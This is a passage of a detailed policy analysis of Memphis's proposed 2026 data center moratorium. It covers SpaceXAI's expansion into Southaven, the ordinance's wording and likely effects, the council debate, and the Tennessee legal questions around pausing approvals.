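On September 1, the day of the moratorium's second reading in Memphis, Southaven's mayor and aldermen approved the design of another SpaceXAI building, listed in the plans as a "data storage warehouse" of roughly 660,000 square feet. The 51-acre site, at 8425 Tulane Road, is across from the company's power plant, and the city had used it for police and fire training. Strebig reported that the company's affiliate MZX Tech received the site in a land swap and gave Southaven 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities.

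Alderman Charlie Hoots cast the only vote against the design. He told Strebig that the company had "made an offer the city couldn't really refuse", but also wished that Southaven had a data center ordinance, "because we don't have any control of it". Southaven's industrial zoning allows storage warehouses, and the city counts data storage as one. Olive Branch, a neighboring city in Mississippi, had passed significant restrictions on data centers on August 18, the same day as the first vote in Memphis. Its planning director thought Southaven and Memphis both had a problem because their codes treated data centers like ordinary warehouses, even though data centers can have very different needs.

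Strebig counted the new building as the company's fifth data center in the area. Hardiman wrote in *SpaceXAI planning data center on land bought from Southaven* that it would join three others nearby, a count that again left out Colossus 1.

The sixth data center became public in much the same way as Minihard. The Mississippi Independent, a news site, had asked the company, eight Southaven officials and the state's environmental regulator about a project called Spam, on the site of a plant that makes the canned meat. None of them answered. Musk then wrote on X that the company expected to have "Gun Range" running by the end of November and Spam in December, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026). Gun Range appears to be the former police training site, which would make it the fifth data center under a new name rather than a seventh. Six is the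 total for the whole Memphis area, including three in Southaven, although Harress wrote that the Southaven development would include six.

Musk said the two new sites would hold about 420,000 GB300s, Baxtel reported. At 2 kilowatts per GB300, plus the same 14 percent for other equipment, the sites would need about 960 megawatts for computing, nearly twice as much as Minihard. That would bring the state-line campus to roughly 2.4 gigawatts, double the capacity of the permanent power plant.

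The company seems to have been in a hurry. In October it disclosed that Mississippi regulators believed construction had started at three of its Southaven sites before it had the required stormwater permits, and that penalties could reach $6.1 million. It was still buying land there in early November, according to the Daily Memphian's *Musk confirms two additional sites near Macrohard data center*. A Memphis moratorium would not have affected that land.

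## August 18, 2026: what the ordinance said and the first vote

The moratorium moved quickly at first. It appeared on a council agenda late in the week before the meeting of Tuesday, August 18. On Monday, the Memphis Flyer could not yet report how long the pause would last, how the ordinance defined a data center or what it would mean for SpaceXAI's expansion. On Tuesday, a committee approved it and all 13 council members voted for it on first reading. The ordinance's wording was broad and seems to have left some important cases to city staff's judgment.

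Published accounts agree that Jana Swearengen-Washington and JB Smiley Jr. sponsored the ordinance, but they disagree about the third sponsor. The Memphis Flyer's Monday preview listed Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, a vocal opponent of the company since 2024. On Tuesday, when it had the ordinance's wording, the Flyer instead listed Jerri Green, the Democratic candidate for governor of Tennessee. Word In Black also named Green as one of the three members who wrote the measure. Green is almost certainly correct, because the Flyer published its preview before it had any details of the ordinance.

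Cooper-Sutton would have been a plausible sponsor, but an awkward partner for Smiley. In a 2025 committee meeting about the land sale, Cooper-Sutton told the company's representative that Musk "does not do good business", and Smiley cut off the microphone because the remarks were getting personal.

### What counted as a data center

The definition, which the Flyer printed in full, covers any "building, structure, campus, or facility" that is "primarily designed for" housing, operating or maintaining servers, data storage, networking gear, "telecommunications infrastructure" or other electronics that process, send or store digital information. It also covers whatever supports that equipment, such as cooling systems, backup generators, substations and batteries. It sets no minimum floor area or power demand.

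The word "primarily" is the main limit on what the ordinance counts as a data center. A hospital with a server room is primarily designed for treating patients, so it doesn't count. But if the hospital put its servers in a separate building, that building would count, even if it used less electricity than a supermarket.

The sponsors' definition of a data center had no exception for hospitals, though city officials had anticipated this problem six weeks earlier. At the July committee meeting on zoning, planning director Brett Ragsdale told members that data centers of many sizes operated throughout the city. Antonio Adams, the city's chief operating officer, didn't want to signal that data centers were bad, because hospitals had them too "and they save lives", The Tri-State Defender reported.

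Read literally, the definition also covers structures that few people would call data centers, such as cell towers and the buildings where phone companies keep their switches, because they are designed mainly to hold telecommunications equipment. Staff would probably have ignored the definition for these, since nobody on the council had complained about cell towers. But a neighbor who wanted to stop a tower could have cited the wording.

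Most data centers in Memphis didn't belong to Musk. Route Fifty's *Local Tennessee officials are putting data center plans on ice to consider* (2026) cited a market intelligence company that counted 13 in operation or under construction there in June. Even if that count included the Southaven building and listed each SpaceXAI data center separately, at least nine had other owners. A pause would have let those nine stay open but made their owners wait to build another.

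Other cities drafted narrower pauses. The 10-megawatt threshold proposed by the City of Savannah would have covered every SpaceXAI data center in Memphis but not a hospital's server building. A draft from the City of Little Rock, Arkansas, instead exempts hospitals, universities and public safety facilities. The Memphis sponsors put together their temporary measure within three weeks of Musk's post, and they may have thought a definition that was too broad was safer than one with a gap in it.

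The definition may still have left a gap, because it depends on what a building is designed for, and SpaceXAI's first three data centers began as a factory and two warehouses. A company converting another warehouse could argue that the building was designed for storage. That argument is weak, because the company's own construction plans would show the servers, but Savannah's explicit ban on conversions ruled it out.

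A pause would also have been hard to enforce in practice, because staff have to know what a building is for. The company had left that out of its March application for Minihard. Under a pause, staff would have needed to ask about any large industrial building with an unusual amount of power or cooling, and to refuse a permit if they got no answer.

### Which permits would stop

The ordinance would temporarily stop "the acceptance, processing, approval, and issuance" of zoning, land use, building and associated infrastructure permits, according to its title, quoted in 512 Pixels' *Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*. Under that wording, staff could not accept new applications, continue reviewing existing ones, or issue permits for projects they had already approved.

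The month of readings gave developers time to file applications before the ordinance became law, but staff would also have had to finish the review and issue the permit by then. That is unlikely for a large building, although a developer could still have claimed in court that filing on time created a vested right.

Hardiman's *Council committee passes data center pause* mentioned only site plans and building permits, the two approvals that staff grant without the council. Rezonings and special use permits already need a council vote, so including them in the pause mainly saved members from turning down projects one at a time.

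The ordinance would not have covered the county's air permits or TVA's decisions on power, so a company could have spent the year arranging electricity for a data center it wasn't yet allowed to start building.

The definition of a data center included "supporting infrastructure," a term broad enough that it could cover the unfinished water recycling plant on Plant Road, which would supply cooling water to Colossus 1. The sponsors can't have wanted to block the plant, since city officials had spent months pressing SpaceXAI to finish it. The pause probably wouldn't have applied, because construction had begun in 2025 and the plant would serve an existing data center. But SpaceXAI had already stopped work once, and an explicit exemption would have removed a possible excuse for further delay.

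### The year and the new rules

The pause would last one year. If the council had passed the ordinance on schedule in mid-September, the pause would have ended around September 2027. Wittenberg described it as a pause until officials could consider new zoning requirements, which fits what the council's attorney later told members about lifting it early.

Savannah's ordinance has standards for granting exceptions, a clause on vested rights and an automatic end date. News reports on the Memphis ordinance mention only the one-year limit. They don't describe a procedure for extending the pause or an appeal for developers who think staff have applied it wrongly.

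A missing extension clause would matter little, because the council could extend the pause by passing another ordinance. A missing exception would be more serious because the definition is so wide. A hospital that needed a new server building halfway through the year would have to persuade the council to amend the ordinance, which takes three readings.

Dries reported that the city would use the year to write data center rules into the Unified Development Code. In July, planners had expected to deal with data centers in an update of Memphis 3.0, the city's comprehensive plan. Ragsdale said then that his office was "more interested in the residential part" of that plan. But SpaceXAI had built on industrial land, where a plan that set goals for residential neighborhoods would have done little to change what staff could approve.

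The noise and distance rules that Smiley found missing would suit a zoning code. Smiley also mentioned community investment, and Swearengen-Washington wanted community benefit arrangements, training pipelines and hiring commitments. These are harder to write into a code. Staff can measure the distance from a building to a school, but a hiring commitment is usually negotiated with a company that still needs permission to build. The chair's aims therefore probably depended on making large data centers a special use, which would require a council vote on each one.

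### How it would have applied to five projects

The ordinance was meant for new data centers, but its definition of a data center could mean either a whole campus or a single building. Another building on Tulane Road could therefore count as an addition to an existing data center or as a new one. As a result, the confusion over whether SpaceXAI had two data centers around Memphis or four could have become a legal dispute.

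| Project | Likely effect of the pause | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 as it runs | None | Clear |
| New building permits inside Colossus 1 | Probably none | Inference |
| Minihard, with its building permit issued | Construction probably continues; later permits could be disputed | Inference |
| Later phases of the 5C Group project | New buildings probably have to wait; work in existing ones is uncertain | Inference |
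| A new site in Southaven | None | Clear |

Colossus 1 could keep running during the pause, which would stop permits, because it doesn't need a new one to operate. Wittenberg reported that the ordinance would not apply to the company's existing data centers, and Hardiman had also called them "unlikely to be affected". The ordinance would not cover Southaven, which is a separate city in Mississippi.

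The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX files $300M worth of permits for Colossus* linked a batch of permit filings for work inside Colossus 1 to Anthropic's expected increase in use of the data center. The $300 million is nearly half the value on Minihard's building permit, so work inside an old building can be a large project. Staff would most likely still have allowed it because it would be work on an existing data center. It is much less certain that they would have allowed a separate new building on the same 217 acres.

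Minneapolis included expansions in its pause. Little Rock's draft exempts upgrades to existing commercial and industrial buildings unless they turn the building into a "hyperscale", or very large, data center. The reports on the Memphis ordinance mention neither approach. If the ordinance had neither, SpaceXAI could have kept adding computers at Colossus 1 throughout the pause, as long as the work stayed inside the existing building.

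Minihard, the company's fourth data center, prompted the ordinance, but the ordinance probably wouldn't have stopped it. Minihard was already under construction in August, and a ban on issuing new permits doesn't cancel existing ones. Word In Black nevertheless reported that Swearengen-Washington expected the pause to give the city time to analyze Minihard's environmental impact. The city could have done that analysis during construction, but the findings would have been more useful for later projects.

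It is unclear whether Minihard needed anything more from the city. Large buildings often require separate permits for electrical, mechanical and fire protection work, and developers don't always get them all at the start. If any were outstanding when the pause began, the title's reference to "associated infrastructure permits" might have let staff withhold them. Doing so would have left a building worth hundreds of millions of dollars half-finished and given its owner a good reason to sue, so staff would probably have treated the later permits as part of the original approval.

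5C Group, a developer that had no part in the dispute over Musk's data centers, is turning the former headquarters of Fred's, a discount store chain, into an AI data center called MEM01. The complex, at 4300 Getwell Road in South Memphis, has nearly a million square feet. On January 23, 2026, 5C obtained a large building permit for the project's third phase, according to Hoodline's *South Memphis Fred’s HQ Site Braces For Massive AI Data Center Buildout* (2026).

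The plan was to expand MEM01 to roughly 60 megawatts, although some of the developer's materials suggested a larger project. By the ratios used earlier, 60 megawatts would supply 30,000 to 48,000 homes, but it is only about a tenth of what Minihard is likely to need for its computing equipment.

The third phase had its permit and could probably have continued. If 5C wanted to put up a new building in a later phase, staff would have had good grounds to refuse. The ordinance's reported wording doesn't make clear whether the company could have installed servers in another part of the old headquarters. 5C could argue that the whole complex was one data center, which the city had approved long before the pause, and the city could reply that a wing of empty offices wasn't yet a data center.

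5C had also been more open with local government than xAI was in 2024. It applied for a 15-year tax reduction known as a PILOT (payment in lieu of taxes), listing about 15 direct jobs with an average wage near $103,400. Such requests go through the EDGE review that xAI had avoided. Yet the pause could have disrupted 5C's plans sooner than SpaceXAI's, because SpaceXAI already had Minihard under way and could build its next data centers in Southaven.

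### The committee session and the vote

The council's committees met on Tuesday before the full council did. The sponsors told their colleagues that the proposal was not "anti-business", and Swearengen-Washington called it a pause, not a ban. Smiley objected to how little the company had told the council.

Councilwoman Janika White asked whether a moratorium could expose the council and the city to litigation or have other "potential collateral consequences". DC Blox had already sued Nashville over its pause and related measures. The risk in Memphis would depend heavily on the cases that the ordinance's wording left uncertain, especially companies that had spent money on a project but still needed a permit.

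The committee approved the ordinance, and the council added it to that afternoon's agenda for first reading. The Greater Memphis Chamber had already urged members to vote no, and Protect Our Aquifer had welcomed the pause. Earlier that day, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy had called for an 18-month moratorium across Tennessee and four other southeastern states.

A plan to spend nearly $3.3 million generated by the Colossus 1 property on neighborhoods within five miles of it was also due for a vote that Tuesday. The plan set aside $1.4 million for home repairs, $500,000 for neighborhood cleanup and $300,000 for blight. It also set aside $100,000 for environmental monitoring, including air quality, and $20,000 for window air conditioners, fans, filters and air purifiers. The total was about half of the $6 million a year that the neighborhoods would have received under the lower tax forecast.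 In October, West Kentucky Star still described the spending as proposed.

All 13 members then voted for the moratorium, including White and Cooper-Sutton. The doubters risked little by voting yes, because two readings were still to come. Two weeks later, members Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren presented their own frameworks for regulating data centers, the Memphis Flyer reported. By October the sponsors' proposed pause had grown from one year to 18 months, and it failed on a 6–6 tie.

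## August 2026: the arguments for and against a pause

All 13 council members voted for the moratorium on first reading. Outside the council, Protect Our Aquifer and State Rep. Justin Pearson supported it, while the Greater Memphis Chamber and Kelly Lomax, the president of Dunavant Global Logistics, opposed it. Neither side proposed closing existing data centers, and Lomax accepted that some residents felt unheard. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether the city had to stop approving new data centers while it dealt with complaints about the old ones.

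### Consent

Smiley and Pearson both complained that SpaceXAI had left people out. Smiley was mainly defending the council's role, and told colleagues that members couldn't claim to represent people "if we're not doing our job", according to the Memphis Flyer. Pearson, speaking for the neighbors, said in a statement the Memphis Flyer published that the company had built its fourth data center without the "knowledge or input" of the communities that would bear the consequences. He represents Boxtown and lives three miles from Colossus 1, Word In Black reported. He was also running for Congress in South Memphis, so his interest in the issue was both personal and political.

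The complaint was long-standing. ProPublica reported in 2025 that residents' only chance to hear from xAI in person had been a county health department hearing that April. Brent Mayo, the xAI executive who attended, read a statement and left before public comments began.

A pause alone would not have given residents more say. Staff would have stopped approving data centers for a year, then resumed approving them by right unless the council had changed the code in the meantime.

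A notice rule would have answered Smiley's complaint more directly. It could have required anyone applying to build something with a very large electrical load to state the building's purpose, and required planning staff to send the application to the council and the neighbors. Under such a rule, council members would have known about Minihard in March, almost five months before Musk's post. The council might also have been able to pass a simple notice rule as fast as the moratorium, since both would need three readings.

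But notice only gives people information, and staff would still have to approve a building that complied with the code. The "input" that Pearson wanted requires a hearing that can change the decision, which in Memphis means making large data centers a special use. That change takes months, and a pause would have kept staff from approving more of them before it took effect. The consent argument therefore supports a pause, but only as a temporary measure until hearings are required. A pause is a much bigger step than necessary for a council member who only wants to be told.

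Notice rules can also alert people too late. LexingtonKY.news reported that even the mayor's office in Lexington, Kentucky, learned of the Lexmark sale only after it was complete. A notice rule tied to permit applications would have applied to that project only at a later stage. Mayor Linda Gorton supported Lexington's pause.

The main accounts of the August debate cite no poll of Memphis residents, so it is hard to tell how many shared Smiley's and Pearson's view. Smart City Memphis, a local blog critical of the mayor, relied on the national finding that seven in 10 Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and saw no reason to think Memphis was different. A July Quinnipiac poll found similar opposition in Pennsylvania, where 74 percent of voters opposed having one in their community, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). But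 these polls measured opposition to a nearby data center, not support for a one-year halt to approvals. Some people who dislike data centers may prefer strict rules to a pause, and some who like them may still want a pause.

An online petition, *Pass Memphis's Data Center Moratorium Now*, began on August 17 and had 233 supporters by September 6. Nashville's petition had more than 500,000, but that campaign involved Brad Paisley and a zoo with endangered leopards. The Memphis petition also listed the fourth data center as already open when it was still under construction. The large crowd that West Kentucky Star reported in the council chambers in October is better evidence of local support, though people who attend council meetings tend to feel more strongly than their neighbors.

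### Time to write the rules

Protect Our Aquifer made the most specific case for the pause. In a statement quoted in the Memphis Flyer, the group argued that the pause would give the city a year to write rules it should have had since 2024. It asked for minimum standards on water sources, air pollution, public notice and community benefits. It also wanted voting seats, presumably on the body drafting the rules, for residents directly affected by data centers, alongside experts from different industries.

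Opponents of the pause thought the city could write rules without stopping projects. Lomax (2026) wrote in *We can have data centers while also protecting Memphis and Memphians* that "a blanket moratorium fixes none of the problems". Hardiman reported that, by September 1, two council members had proposed their own regulatory frameworks as part of a search for middle ground.

TVA provided an example of this approach on August 20, two days after the first vote. Its board approved a separate, higher electricity rate for data centers, starting October 1, according to The Daily Memphian's *What we do and don’t know about TVA’s data center rate hikes* (2026). A rate can apply to data centers that are already open, so a developer gains little by hurrying to finish before it starts. A new zoning standard usually applies only to later approvals, so a developer who applies early may avoid it. That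 risk gave the sponsors a good reason to want a pause for zoning rules, but it wouldn't justify one for electricity prices.

Memphis's record supports both sides. The city had approved data centers without interruption since 2024 and had written no rules for them, which makes it harder to believe it would write them promptly if approvals continued. But two years had already passed, which suggests that lack of time wasn't the main obstacle. If the council lacked the will to regulate its largest new taxpayers, a third year might not help. The better argument for a pause may be that it sets a deadline. Developers would want the rules finished so they could build, and council members would have to explain any delay.

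Nashville's experience partly supports both sides. The city wrote its rules in less than two months, which suggests that Memphis didn't need a full year for zoning alone. But the council still wanted a pause afterward. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's article *Nashville Has Begun Regulating Data Centers* (2026) urged council members to strengthen the rules before the pause expired.

Some of Protect Our Aquifer's standards would also be harder to write than others. The table is an assessment of how much the council could achieve by changing the zoning code.

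| Standard | What a new zoning code could do | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Water sources | Require cooling systems that reuse water, as Nashville does | Water use at existing data centers |
| Air pollution | Restrict power generation on new sites | County air permits and the turbines in Mississippi |
| Public notice | Require letters and a hearing for each large data center | Construction that already has permits |
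| Community benefits | Give the council a vote on each project, and so a chance to negotiate | Companies that don't need another approval |

Notice is the easiest of the four, because the council could extend the code's existing procedure for rezonings to data centers. Community benefits are probably the hardest, because the city would have to negotiate most of them one project at a time.

The city would also need better information. Brookings noted that researchers' estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly because companies keep construction and operating data private. It used the opposition to xAI in Memphis as an example of what happens when residents lack reliable public information. A year without new permits would not produce this information, so city officials would have to ask SpaceXAI and the other owners for their water use, power demand and backup generation, and decide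 what to do if any owner refused. A rule requiring those disclosures might be the most useful one to write first.

### Competitiveness and leverage

The Chamber urged the council to vote no, arguing that a moratorium would make Memphis less competitive. It said that several communities oppose data centers because they "lack the power, infrastructure, water capacity ...", but that Memphis had these things. It argued that a pause would give up the city's leverage when its position "has never been stronger".

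The claim about power is the easiest to check, and it overstated Memphis's advantage. In January 2025, when xAI was expanding Colossus 1, MLGW head Doug McGowen warned reporters that "we are dealing with the physical realities of what our utility system can provide" (Fortune, 2025). The grid eventually supplied Colossus 1 with about 300 megawatts, but Colossus 2 still ran mainly on the Southaven turbines. Memphis may be a good place to build a data center next to a private power plant, but Southaven has the same advantage.

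The Chamber's argument about water was stronger, in that the city has a large aquifer. But many residents objected to using drinking water for cooling when treated sewage would do, and the plant that would supply the treated sewage was unfinished. Logistics matter less to a data center than to a warehouse or factory, because a data center receives equipment but sends out data rather than goods.

The two sides also disagreed about where the city's leverage came from. The Chamber thought it came from Memphis being a place where developers want to build. Swearengen-Washington thought the city also needed to be able to withhold something, and said a moratorium would give it "time and a voice".

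The water recycling plant shows the limits of the Chamber's idea. Memphis had been an attractive location for SpaceXAI since 2024, yet the city still had no binding agreement requiring the company to finish the plant. When Mayor Young announced that SpaceXAI's president, Michael Nicolls, was "committed to resuming construction" by early 2027, community members asked the city to get the promise in writing, the Memphis Flyer reported. In August, Protect Our Aquifer was still asking for a detailed schedule and a completion date.

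A city can also bargain by offering rewards while construction continues. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, proposed standards that developers would have to meet in return for faster permits, tax incentives and coordinated help from the state. The state House voted 134 to 68 in June to write them into law, but the Senate had not acted, Truth on the Market reported. A similar offer would probably have had little influence on SpaceXAI in Memphis, because the company had already skipped the local tax break and could get buildings on industrial land approved by right. The best argument for withholding approval instead is that Memphis had few rewards left to offer.

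The evidence from other places is mixed:

- In Nashville, DC Blox scaled back its plans after the city paused permits. This is the clearest sign of a developer making concessions. But the company also faced new zoning rules, a possible forced purchase and a famous opponent, so the pause can't take all the credit.
- West Memphis, Arkansas, across the Mississippi River, has a $25 million fund for weatherizing homes, repairing roofs and electrical hazards, and improving energy efficiency. A separate fund is giving $1.25 million to local nonprofits. ThinkTennessee (2026), a policy group, described both in an August brief on data centers. Nothing in its description suggests that a moratorium was necessary to get them.
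- Seattle adopted a one-year pause on June 9. A critic writing in The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) called it "symbolic politics" with "real costs". But the column came out on August 17, only ten weeks later, which is too soon to know how much investment the city lost.

Local bans nationwide had delayed only three projects by October. If pauses rarely delay anything, they probably do little damage to a city's economy, but they also give the city little leverage. Memphis could have been an exception because developers were already building there and wanted to build more. The Chamber was right that this gave the city leverage, but it didn't explain why the city had gotten so little from that leverage.

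### Who bears the burden and who gets the money

Pearson made the fairness argument most forcefully, saying in his August statement, "People should never be sacrificed to serve technology." Freedmen founded Boxtown, the historically Black neighborhood nearest Colossus 1, in 1863, Word In Black noted. Its residents already lived with heavy industry when xAI arrived. At the April 2025 hearing, many speakers pointed out that the American Lung Association had given the city an "F" for ozone, Fortune reported.

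In an op-ed for The Commercial Appeal, Pearson also argued that Colossus 1 alone needs over 300 megawatts of power and "millions of gallons" of fresh drinking water for cooling. The power figure is accurate. The water figure, as Word In Black quoted it, has no time period. In 2024 the utility expected the site to use about a million gallons a day, so "millions" is true over a few days but may be too high for a single day.

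Opponents of the pause answered that the same neighborhoods needed the money. Mayor Young had argued this since the dispute over Colossus 1. In *Mayor Young on xAI* (Young, 2025), he called the project a chance to build something better for communities that had "waited far too long for real investment". Lomax warned that a pause would stop new construction jobs and growth in the tax base.

The neighborhoods' share of the tax revenue was much less certain than these arguments implied. At the April 2025 hearing, Mayo predicted that tax revenue from the data center would probably exceed $100 million by 2026. West Kentucky Star reported that the neighborhoods' share for fiscal year 2026 was $3.3 million. That share is a quarter of the city's revenue from the property, so the city must have collected about $13 million. Mayo may have been counting county and other taxes too, and a later tax bill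 would include more equipment. Smart City Memphis put the new taxes at more than $25 million, about a quarter of what Mayo had predicted.

The money also doesn't necessarily go to the people exposed to the most pollution. The spending plan the council took up in August covered the area within five miles of Colossus 1. By then the temporary turbines were several miles away in Southaven, where their exhaust affected neighborhoods on both sides of the state line. A family in Boxtown might get help with home repairs while a family farther south breathed more of the nitrogen dioxide.

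Other supporters of limits rejected the exchange altogether. In *Other cities have limited data center development. Memphis can too* (2026), community organizer Richard Massey called it a "false choice" to say that Memphis must accept data centers without safeguards or be left behind. He wanted the city to treat clean air, clean water and affordable energy as non-negotiable. The petition's organizers objected to a company building first and the neighborhood getting repairs later.

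*The Memphis data center moratorium is about putting people first, not corporations* (Scott, 2026) begins with a visit to a young cousin in the hospital during extreme heat. The child's illness explains why many residents didn't think of the dispute as a question of tax revenue, although a single case can't show what a data center does to people's health.

A pause would not have changed the burden from existing data centers or the taxes they paid. It would have affected only new ones, so the fairness argument depends on what those would be like. If the new rules kept gas turbines away from homes, waiting a year for them would cost the neighborhoods some tax money but spare them some pollution, which seems a reasonable trade. But if the next data center went to Southaven instead, the neighborhoods near the border could get the pollution without the tax money.

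### Existing sites and the state line

Both sides agreed that the pause would not affect existing data centers. Lomax objected that a moratorium would leave the running plants "exactly where they are". Protect Our Aquifer said the decision would not "close or reverse" them, but still thought the pause was worthwhile because the city could protect residents from whatever came next.

By October, Musk was aiming for about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in the Memphis area by the end of 2026 and 13 or more by the end of 2027, according to *Paul Young defiende pausa de 135 días para nuevas solicitudes* (Cardozo, 2026). The first figure is close to what the known sites would need once finished, but the second would require several times as much, in places the company hadn't announced. Musk had given a similar forecast for the whole company in August, so perhaps not all of the 13 gigawatts would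 be near Memphis, and his forecasts are often optimistic. But the company would still have to find somewhere to put even a third of that growth, and a pause could keep it out of the city for a year.

Much of it might then go to Mississippi. Some groups that support moratoriums recognize this problem. One is the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Its *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* describes local pauses as strong and important, but warns that they may push construction into a neighboring area with weaker protections. The institute therefore favors pauses that cover a larger area. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* uses Memphis as an example, describing a project that moved across the state line after local opposition.

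That example is only partly convincing, because the turbines went to Southaven but Colossus 2 stayed in Memphis. The company also put Minihard on the Memphis side, when opposition to it was stronger than in 2024. The company seems to choose sites mainly for speed, and it will use either side of the state line.

It is hard to say how much development a pause would have pushed out of Memphis, because SpaceXAI was already acquiring land in Southaven in the summer of 2026, before Memphis had passed anything. If SpaceXAI had filled those sites first anyway, a one-year pause in Memphis might have changed very little. A company with fewer options, such as 5C Group at the old Fred's headquarters, would more likely have waited for the pause to end.

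Strict permanent rules could also drive data centers over the border, so displacement isn't an argument against pauses in particular. A developer can wait for a pause to end but has to build elsewhere if it can't comply with a permanent rule. SpaceXAI was unusually impatient, so it is more likely than most developers to leave because of a short delay. But if a city never regulated data centers for fear of losing them to its neighbors, it would have no way to protect residents.

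A regional pause would solve this only if it covered the right states. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy proposed an 18-month pause for five states, but Mississippi was not one of them, so SpaceXAI could have kept building in Southaven even if all five had agreed.

The state line matters even more for air pollution, because most of the people in the area affected by the Southaven turbines live in Tennessee. If Memphis allowed a data center on the condition that it used grid power, the city could enforce that condition. If the same data center were built in Mississippi, Memphis would have no say over its turbines. This is the strongest practical argument against a long pause, though it supports good rules in Memphis at least as much as it supports continuing without any.

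### The mayor, the company and other groups

Mayor Young defended xAI in 2025 but called for rules in 2026. In an August 13 op-ed, *Data center investment requires new rules for growth*, he argued that successful communities would be able to support major investment "while maintaining the trust of the people who call them home" (Young, 2026). The op-ed came out just before the moratorium appeared on a council agenda. It shows that Young wanted regulation, but it is weak evidence of his view on stopping approvals.

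Young's position was much clearer by October. Early that month he ordered a 90-day study, led by the city's chief operating officer, of how to regulate large data centers. After the council passed its 135-day pause, Young said the city needed to stop approving projects until it had rules, whether that took 135 days or a year, Cardozo reported. He acknowledged that residents who wanted a longer pause were frustrated, and said the city could extend it. He had met senior SpaceXAI representatives but not Musk.

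Politics may have contributed to the change. Smart City Memphis expected data centers to be an issue in the next mayoral election, then 14 months away, and named Pearson, Smiley and Green as possible candidates. It also complained that Young talked about economic opportunity without giving job and salary numbers. Young had won in 2023 with 27.6 percent of the vote, so a small shift in support could matter. But he was already calling for rules before the council's first vote, and a mayor who wants data centers to stay welcome has good reasons to regulate them.

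SpaceXAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the pause. The Chamber, whose biggest investor in 2025 was SpaceXAI, defended continued construction, but it was not necessarily speaking for the company. SpaceXAI could reasonably have opposed the ordinance because it might need more permits, or ignored it because Minihard was already under construction.

MLGW also seems to have stayed out of the debate over the pause. McGowen, like Young, supported TVA's higher rates for data centers. MLGW (2024) explained in a fact sheet about xAI that by law it cannot refuse service that a customer "can reasonably" demand and that it can supply. It may set conditions that protect the reliability of the grid, but it can't discriminate, and TVA could cancel MLGW's contract if it did. MLGW therefore couldn't have turned data centers away just because they were unpopular. To stop them for that reason,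 the council would have to use land-use rules.

Labor unions don't appear to have made public statements either, although construction workers had a lot at stake. Lomax cited their jobs as a reason to vote no. A one-year pause would have let work continue on Minihard and other permitted projects, so the job losses would have come mostly from projects that hadn't started.

The NAACP was suing over the Southaven turbines, which the Memphis ordinance would not have covered. It wanted permits and pollution controls for the power plant, but its lawsuit does not show what it thought of a pause on new buildings in Memphis. The main news reports on the August vote also leave out neighborhood associations, and quote Pearson and Protect Our Aquifer on the residents' behalf. The omission is notable because the debate is about consent, and it may be why Protect Our Aquifer asked for residents to have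 their own votes.

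## Whether the city had the legal power to pause data centers

The Daily Memphian's *Data center moratorium proposals delayed until October* reported that the proposed moratorium was losing momentum by mid-September as questions mounted about the council's authority to ban data centers. Whether the council had that authority depends mainly on Tennessee law and partly on the US Constitution.

The council's attorney, Allan Wade, warned members on September 1 that they couldn't continue a moratorium "indefinitely", the Memphis Flyer reported. But he also told them that passing the ordinance would give them time to develop rules, which suggests he was warning only against open-ended pauses.

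### Whether a Tennessee city can pause approvals

A city with the power to zone land can argue that it may also pause development briefly while it rewrites its zoning rules. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the state. According to *Moratorium Nation*, an April 2026 guide for researchers and local officials, the authority to adopt a moratorium, the procedure for adopting one and its maximum length vary significantly from place to place.

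Tennessee's vested rights law protects certain projects from new rules but does not otherwise limit a city's zoning authority, according to MTAS's *Zoning with Vested Property Rights*, which cites Tenn. Code § 13-4-310(g)(3). That supports a city's case for pausing projects nobody has applied for yet.

The best text for opponents of the pause is *Tenn. Code § 29-43-101*, in which the Tennessee General Assembly declared that property owners should expect a city to judge a permit application "on the law in effect at the time of application". It also declared that an owner's freedom from the threat of "potential local regulation" outweighs a local government's need to work out the details of a zoning change. The main purpose of a moratorium is to give a city time to work out those details.

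But the legislature was rejecting something narrower, the "pending ordinance doctrine", which the Tennessee Supreme Court had described in a 2007 case between Harding Academy and Nashville. The doctrine let a city refuse a permit because of an ordinance it was still considering. Once a moratorium has passed its final reading, it is no longer pending and is part of the law in effect when the next company applies. The statute therefore doesn't clearly forbid a pause, although a judge who read the legislature's purpose broadly might be unsympathetic to one.

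Knoxville, Nashville and at least three Tennessee counties adopted pauses in 2026 despite the legal risk. This shows that their lawyers thought the risk was acceptable, but not that a court would agree. David Raybin, an attorney NewsChannel 5 interviewed about data centers, thought local governments in the state didn't have a lot of authority.

The Memphis ordinance also had a procedural weakness. It would have suspended approvals that staff must otherwise grant under the Unified Development Code. That closely resembles an amendment to the code, and amendments need a hearing before the Land Use Control Board. The moratorium went to a council committee within days of appearing on an agenda, and the main accounts from August and September mention no board hearing. If a judge treated the pause as a zoning amendment, the city could lose for skipping the hearing, even if Tennessee cities are generally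 free to pause data centers.

The city could reply that it was only giving its own staff a temporary instruction, but that is less convincing for a measure that would take away a right to build for a year. The objection looked fairly strong, though the council could easily have fixed the problem by sending the ordinance to the board before the third reading.

### Acting without the county

The code Memphis shares with its county was probably a smaller problem. The council had considered changes to the code that would apply only inside Memphis, so the city and county don't seem to have to act together on every change. Knoxville also shares a planning agency with its county, and its city council passed its own pause.

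A city-only pause would require the joint planning office to refuse an application for a site inside Memphis and accept an identical one for a site outside. That would be awkward, but the office's staff already apply the two governments' different decisions depending on where the land is.

Sarah Houston's request for a joint city-county ordinance was good advice about policy, but it isn't evidence that a city-only pause would be void.

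### What vested rights protect

Vested rights were the strongest objection to the ordinance, at least for companies that had already filed applications. The Vested Property Rights Act of 2014, which took effect on January 1, 2015, limits cities' ability to apply new development standards to existing projects, as MTAS's *Vested Property Rights* explains. If a project's protection began on February 1, 2020, for example, a city could not hold it to standards adopted after that day, according to the Southeast Tennessee Development District's *Vested Property Rights* (2025). The act also protects a project from any zoning action that would "otherwise delay" it, as a moratorium would.

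Most disputes are about when the protection starts. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *2019 Tennessee Code* (2019), a project kept the standards in effect when the city approved its preliminary plan or issued its building permit. A company that had only submitted an application could still be subject to new rules.

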